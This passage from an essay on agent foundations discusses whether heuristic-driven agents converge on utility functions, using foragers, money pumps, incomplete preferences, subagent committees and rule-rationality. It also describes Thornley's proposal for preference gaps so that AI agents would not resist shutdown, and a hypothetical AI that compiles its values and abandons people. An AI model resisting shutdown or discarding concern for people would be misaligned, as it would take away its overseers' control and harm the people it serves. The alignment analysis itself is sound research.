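In reply, Turner called Ruthenis's model thoughtful but didn't see why the heuristics would lose control to the planner when they could keep using it as a tool. He also doubted that a mind would search for the plan that gets closest to a target. If he wanted ice cream within three hours, such a search might produce a plan to spend all his money on hiring friends to buy it from different shops. Ruthenis answered that the target would include limits on time and effort, and that people plan by narrowing down their options, not by comparing every possible plan.

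Turner's doubts about the strength of urges are harder to answer. When two goals conflict and the agent can't find a common purpose, Ruthenis suggests that it could add up the strengths of its urges and choose whatever makes the total smallest. Suppose a forager sees a bush 10 metres out in the open. After it has walked *x* metres, its urge to go on has strength 10 − *x* and its urge to retreat has strength *x*²/4. If it simply follows the stronger urge, it stops where the two are equal, at about 4.6 metres. The total,

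10 − *x* + *x*²/4,

is smallest at 2 metres. A forager that adopted this total as its utility function would therefore behave differently from the one whose values it was supposed to capture.

Another utility function does fit the old behaviour. If the strength of each urge measures how much the forager gains or loses by taking another step, the best place to stop is where the gain equals the loss, at 4.6 metres. The same urges give different values depending on what the forager takes their strength to mean. Ruthenis admitted he had found no general way to describe how an agent should resolve such conflicts. He told Turner that his argument requires only that the agent prefer some states of the world to others.

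The vocabulary can make the conclusion seem better supported than it is. *Danger of suggestive terminology*, on Turner's website, repeats an old complaint about AI programmers who name a piece of code "goal" or "understand" and then credit the program with goals or understanding. Ruthenis calls heuristics "proto-values", which makes it sound natural for them to grow into values. He does ask whether the skill of folding a blanket counts as a proto-value, and decides that every heuristic does, though a skill like this would have very little influence.

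They disagreed most sharply about where the process ends. Ruthenis wrote that, at the limit of optimality, everything tends to become a *wrapper-mind*, an agent that uses all its abilities to pursue one fixed goal. He argued that an agent with the training objective as its goal could devise any heuristic it needed, so given enough time it would do at least as well as any collection of heuristics. This may be true, but it doesn't show that training would produce such an agent, and his own model includes a reason why training can't do so directly.

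His best reply is that an agent trained to make people happy in one society could simply learn that society's norms, but an agent that had to succeed in many societies, each with unfamiliar norms, would benefit from working out what norms are for. As with Robson's theorem about utility functions, the conclusion depends on how many different situations the agent has faced.

### A concession and its limits

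In a separate discussion, someone asked Turner whether an agent made of context-bound shards would eventually become something like an expected utility maximiser. He replied that a wide range of such minds probably would. In his example, an agent cares about dogs and diamonds. If it daydreams about dogs at work, it does worse in life and ends up with fewer of both. Given time and the ability to change itself, it would have reason, for the sake of both dogs and diamonds, to adopt a procedure that avoids such interference.

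Turner called this a "somewhat mild statement" because he sees the utility function as a yardstick that the agent would choose for making trade-offs. The agent would reject any function that it could foresee leading to results it now finds absurd, such as filling half the universe with tiny objects that only technically count as dogs. It would also have little reason to work out preferences for bizarre situations it doesn't expect to encounter.

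The questioner still worried that the agent might choose a bad utility function by mistake, or one that suits its own values but not ours, and that competition might force it to choose before it was ready. Turner's safeguard also covers only results that the agent can foresee. A utility function could match the agent's habits in every case the agent thinks of and still lead to an absurd action in a case it overlooks. This is the problem of distribution shift again, except that the agent itself now relies on the description.

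### A money pump

The best-known reason to expect pressure towards a utility function is that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose everything it owns through trades it considers worthwhile. Take the forager whose rule about sweetness and size makes it prefer berry A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose it has berry A and 10 nuts, and will give up a nut for a berry it prefers:

| Trade | It gives | It gets | It then has |
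|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and a nut | C | C and 9 nuts |
| 2 | C and a nut | B | B and 8 nuts |
| 3 | B and a nut | A | A and 7 nuts |

After three trades, the forager has the same berry as before and three fewer nuts. After ten, it has no nuts left. Philosophers call this a *money pump*.

A forager with a little foresight can avoid this version. Suppose it knows that the trader will offer these three trades and leave as soon as the forager refuses one. It can predict that if it accepts the second trade, it will also accept the third and end up with A and 7 nuts. It would rather refuse the second and keep C and 9 nuts. It therefore makes only the first trade, giving up one nut for a berry it likes better. Wlodek Rabinowicz and other philosophers have designed longer sequences that also work on agents with foresight, because refusing one offer leads to another.

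The forager could also protect itself by refusing anything it likes less than something it has already given up. After trading A for C, it would refuse B because it prefers A to B. The trader could no longer profit, even though the forager's preferences among the berries would still be cyclic and no utility function over berries would fit them. Being open to a money pump is therefore a reason for the forager to change something, but adopting a utility function is only one of the changes it could make.

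The pressure also depends on how often an agent meets such a trader. A forager may never meet one, but an AI that buys and sells for its owner might meet people looking for this weakness every day.

### Gaps in preferences

The case against incomplete preferences is weaker. Suppose the forager has no preference between a small sweet berry and a large bland one, and still has none when a nut is added to either. It starts with the sweet berry and a nut. A trader offers the bland berry in exchange for both, and then offers the sweet berry for the bland one. The forager has no reason to refuse either trade. If it accepts both trades, it ends up with the sweet berry and no nut, which it considers worse than what it started with.

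The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that an agent like this need not make both trades. Under the rule that stopped the money pump, a forager that has traded away a sweet berry and a nut will refuse a sweet berry without the nut. It keeps the bland berry, which it doesn't consider worse than what it started with. Thornley also argues more broadly that no theorem shows such agents must do worse by their own standards, because the theorems people cite in this debate either assume completeness or prove something else.

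Designers might even want such gaps in an agent's preferences. In 2025, Thornley proposed training AI agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. An agent that has no preference between running for a short time and a long time would have little reason to resist being switched off. The proposal would work only if the agent didn't fill this gap when it reflected on its preferences.

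John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gave another reason to doubt that agents need a single utility function. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), he pointed out that a stock market can resist money pumps even though no single utility function describes it. He proposed treating such a system as a committee of *subagents*, each with its own utility function, that makes a change only if none of them objects. A forager with one subagent that cares about food and another that cares about safety would have no preference between two options whenever the subagents disagreed.

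Wentworth and David Lorell partly withdrew this argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), because the members of a committee can gain by making agreements in advance. Suppose that each day the forager is equally likely to get one of two offers:

| Offer | Effect on food | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| A rich bush in the open | +10 | −1 |
| A well-hidden place to rest | −1 | +10 |

If each part can veto a change, the forager refuses both offers and gains nothing. If the parts agree beforehand to accept both, each gains an average of ½ × 10 − ½ × 1 = 4.5 a day. The forager then behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of food and safety.

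*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* identifies the extra assumption, which is that the agent doesn't pass up free money. The speaker who defends utility functions grants that, without this assumption, immunity to money pumps isn't enough to imply a utility function. The veto makes the forager safe from traders, but by refusing both offers the forager gives up 4.5 units of food and 4.5 of safety a day.

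This agreement still leaves most of the trade-off undecided. Accepting the rich bush makes sense if a unit of food is worth more than a tenth of a unit of safety, and accepting the resting place makes sense if it is worth less than ten units. Any weight between 0.1 and 10 therefore leads to the same agreement. Further kinds of offer would narrow this range, but an agent that meets only a few kinds can avoid every loss without settling how much safety a unit of food is worth.

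The parts must also be able to keep their agreements. When the rich bush appears, the forager's fear is as strong as it was before the agreement, so the forager may still run for cover. Software that can edit itself might remove the fear, but an animal can't easily do that.

### Reasons to keep the rules

Even an agent that knows exactly what it values may have good reason to keep using heuristics. Suppose a forager picks ten berries an hour by colour, and nine of them are sweet. If it worked out which berry was best each time, all its berries would be sweet, but it would have time to pick only eight. A forager that wants sweet berries will therefore keep picking by colour. It uses its value to choose the heuristic, but not to pick each berry. Sripada describes people in the same way.

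Ruthenis accepts that fast heuristics are worth keeping, since an agent that deliberates about everything will lose a fight. Formulating the values also takes time. In another discussion of wrapper-minds, a commenter observed that someone who values time with his family would be foolish to first spend years ranking every possible world. An AI that could copy itself exactly, heuristics included, also wouldn't need an explicit utility function to build a successor with the same values.

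The economist Robert Aumann distinguishes *act-rationality*, choosing the best action each time, from *rule-rationality*, following a rule that does well on average. He applies this to the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People often refuse small offers from strangers they will never meet again, although even a small sum is better than nothing. Aumann argues that refusing insulting offers is a good rule in everyday life, where other people learn how we respond.

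Suppose someone has 100 such dealings, each over how to split 10 coins. In 95 of them, the other person knows his reputation and offers him 4 coins if he is known to refuse small offers, or 1 coin if he isn't. The other five are anonymous, and in each the other person offers him 1 coin.

| Policy | Coins |
|---|---|
| Accept every offer | 100 |
| Refuse every small offer | 380 |
| Refuse small offers except in anonymous dealings | 385 |

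The last policy is the best, but by only 5 coins. If he once mistook a public dealing for an anonymous one and lost his reputation, he would lose 3 coins in every later public dealing. Even with only two public dealings left, that loss would exceed the gain. He would therefore do well to keep the simple rule even after careful thought. An observer who knows that he values money could explain why he has the rule, but would wrongly predict that he will accept the anonymous offers.

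An agent may also misunderstand what its own rules achieve. The forager that ate 6 berries and 3 nuts a day concluded that it valued 120 units of energy. Suppose nuts also contain a mineral it needs but has no concept of. Nuts are harder to find, so after adopting its new value it eats only berries, 12 a day, and falls ill. Its old habit had prevented a deficiency that neither its world model nor its new value accounted for.

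The forager's one advantage over an outside observer is that it can imagine a day with 12 berries and no nuts and notice that it still feels an urge to look for nuts. It then has to decide whether this urge is evidence of something else that matters or just an old habit to overcome. Neither the urge itself nor a complete record of the forager's behaviour would settle this. So Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behaviour alone can't separate an agent's values from its mistakes also applies when the agent is studying itself.

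A cautious agent might respond by stopping early. Ruthenis allows for this and suggests that people come to hold firm moral rules this way, by refusing to merge "don't kill" into some broader aim and accepting that their choices will be less coherent. In reply to another commenter, he added that it isn't obvious we would want an AI to compile its values completely. An AI that cared about people might decide they were just one example of something more general, and give them up as easily as the vain man gave up his cars.
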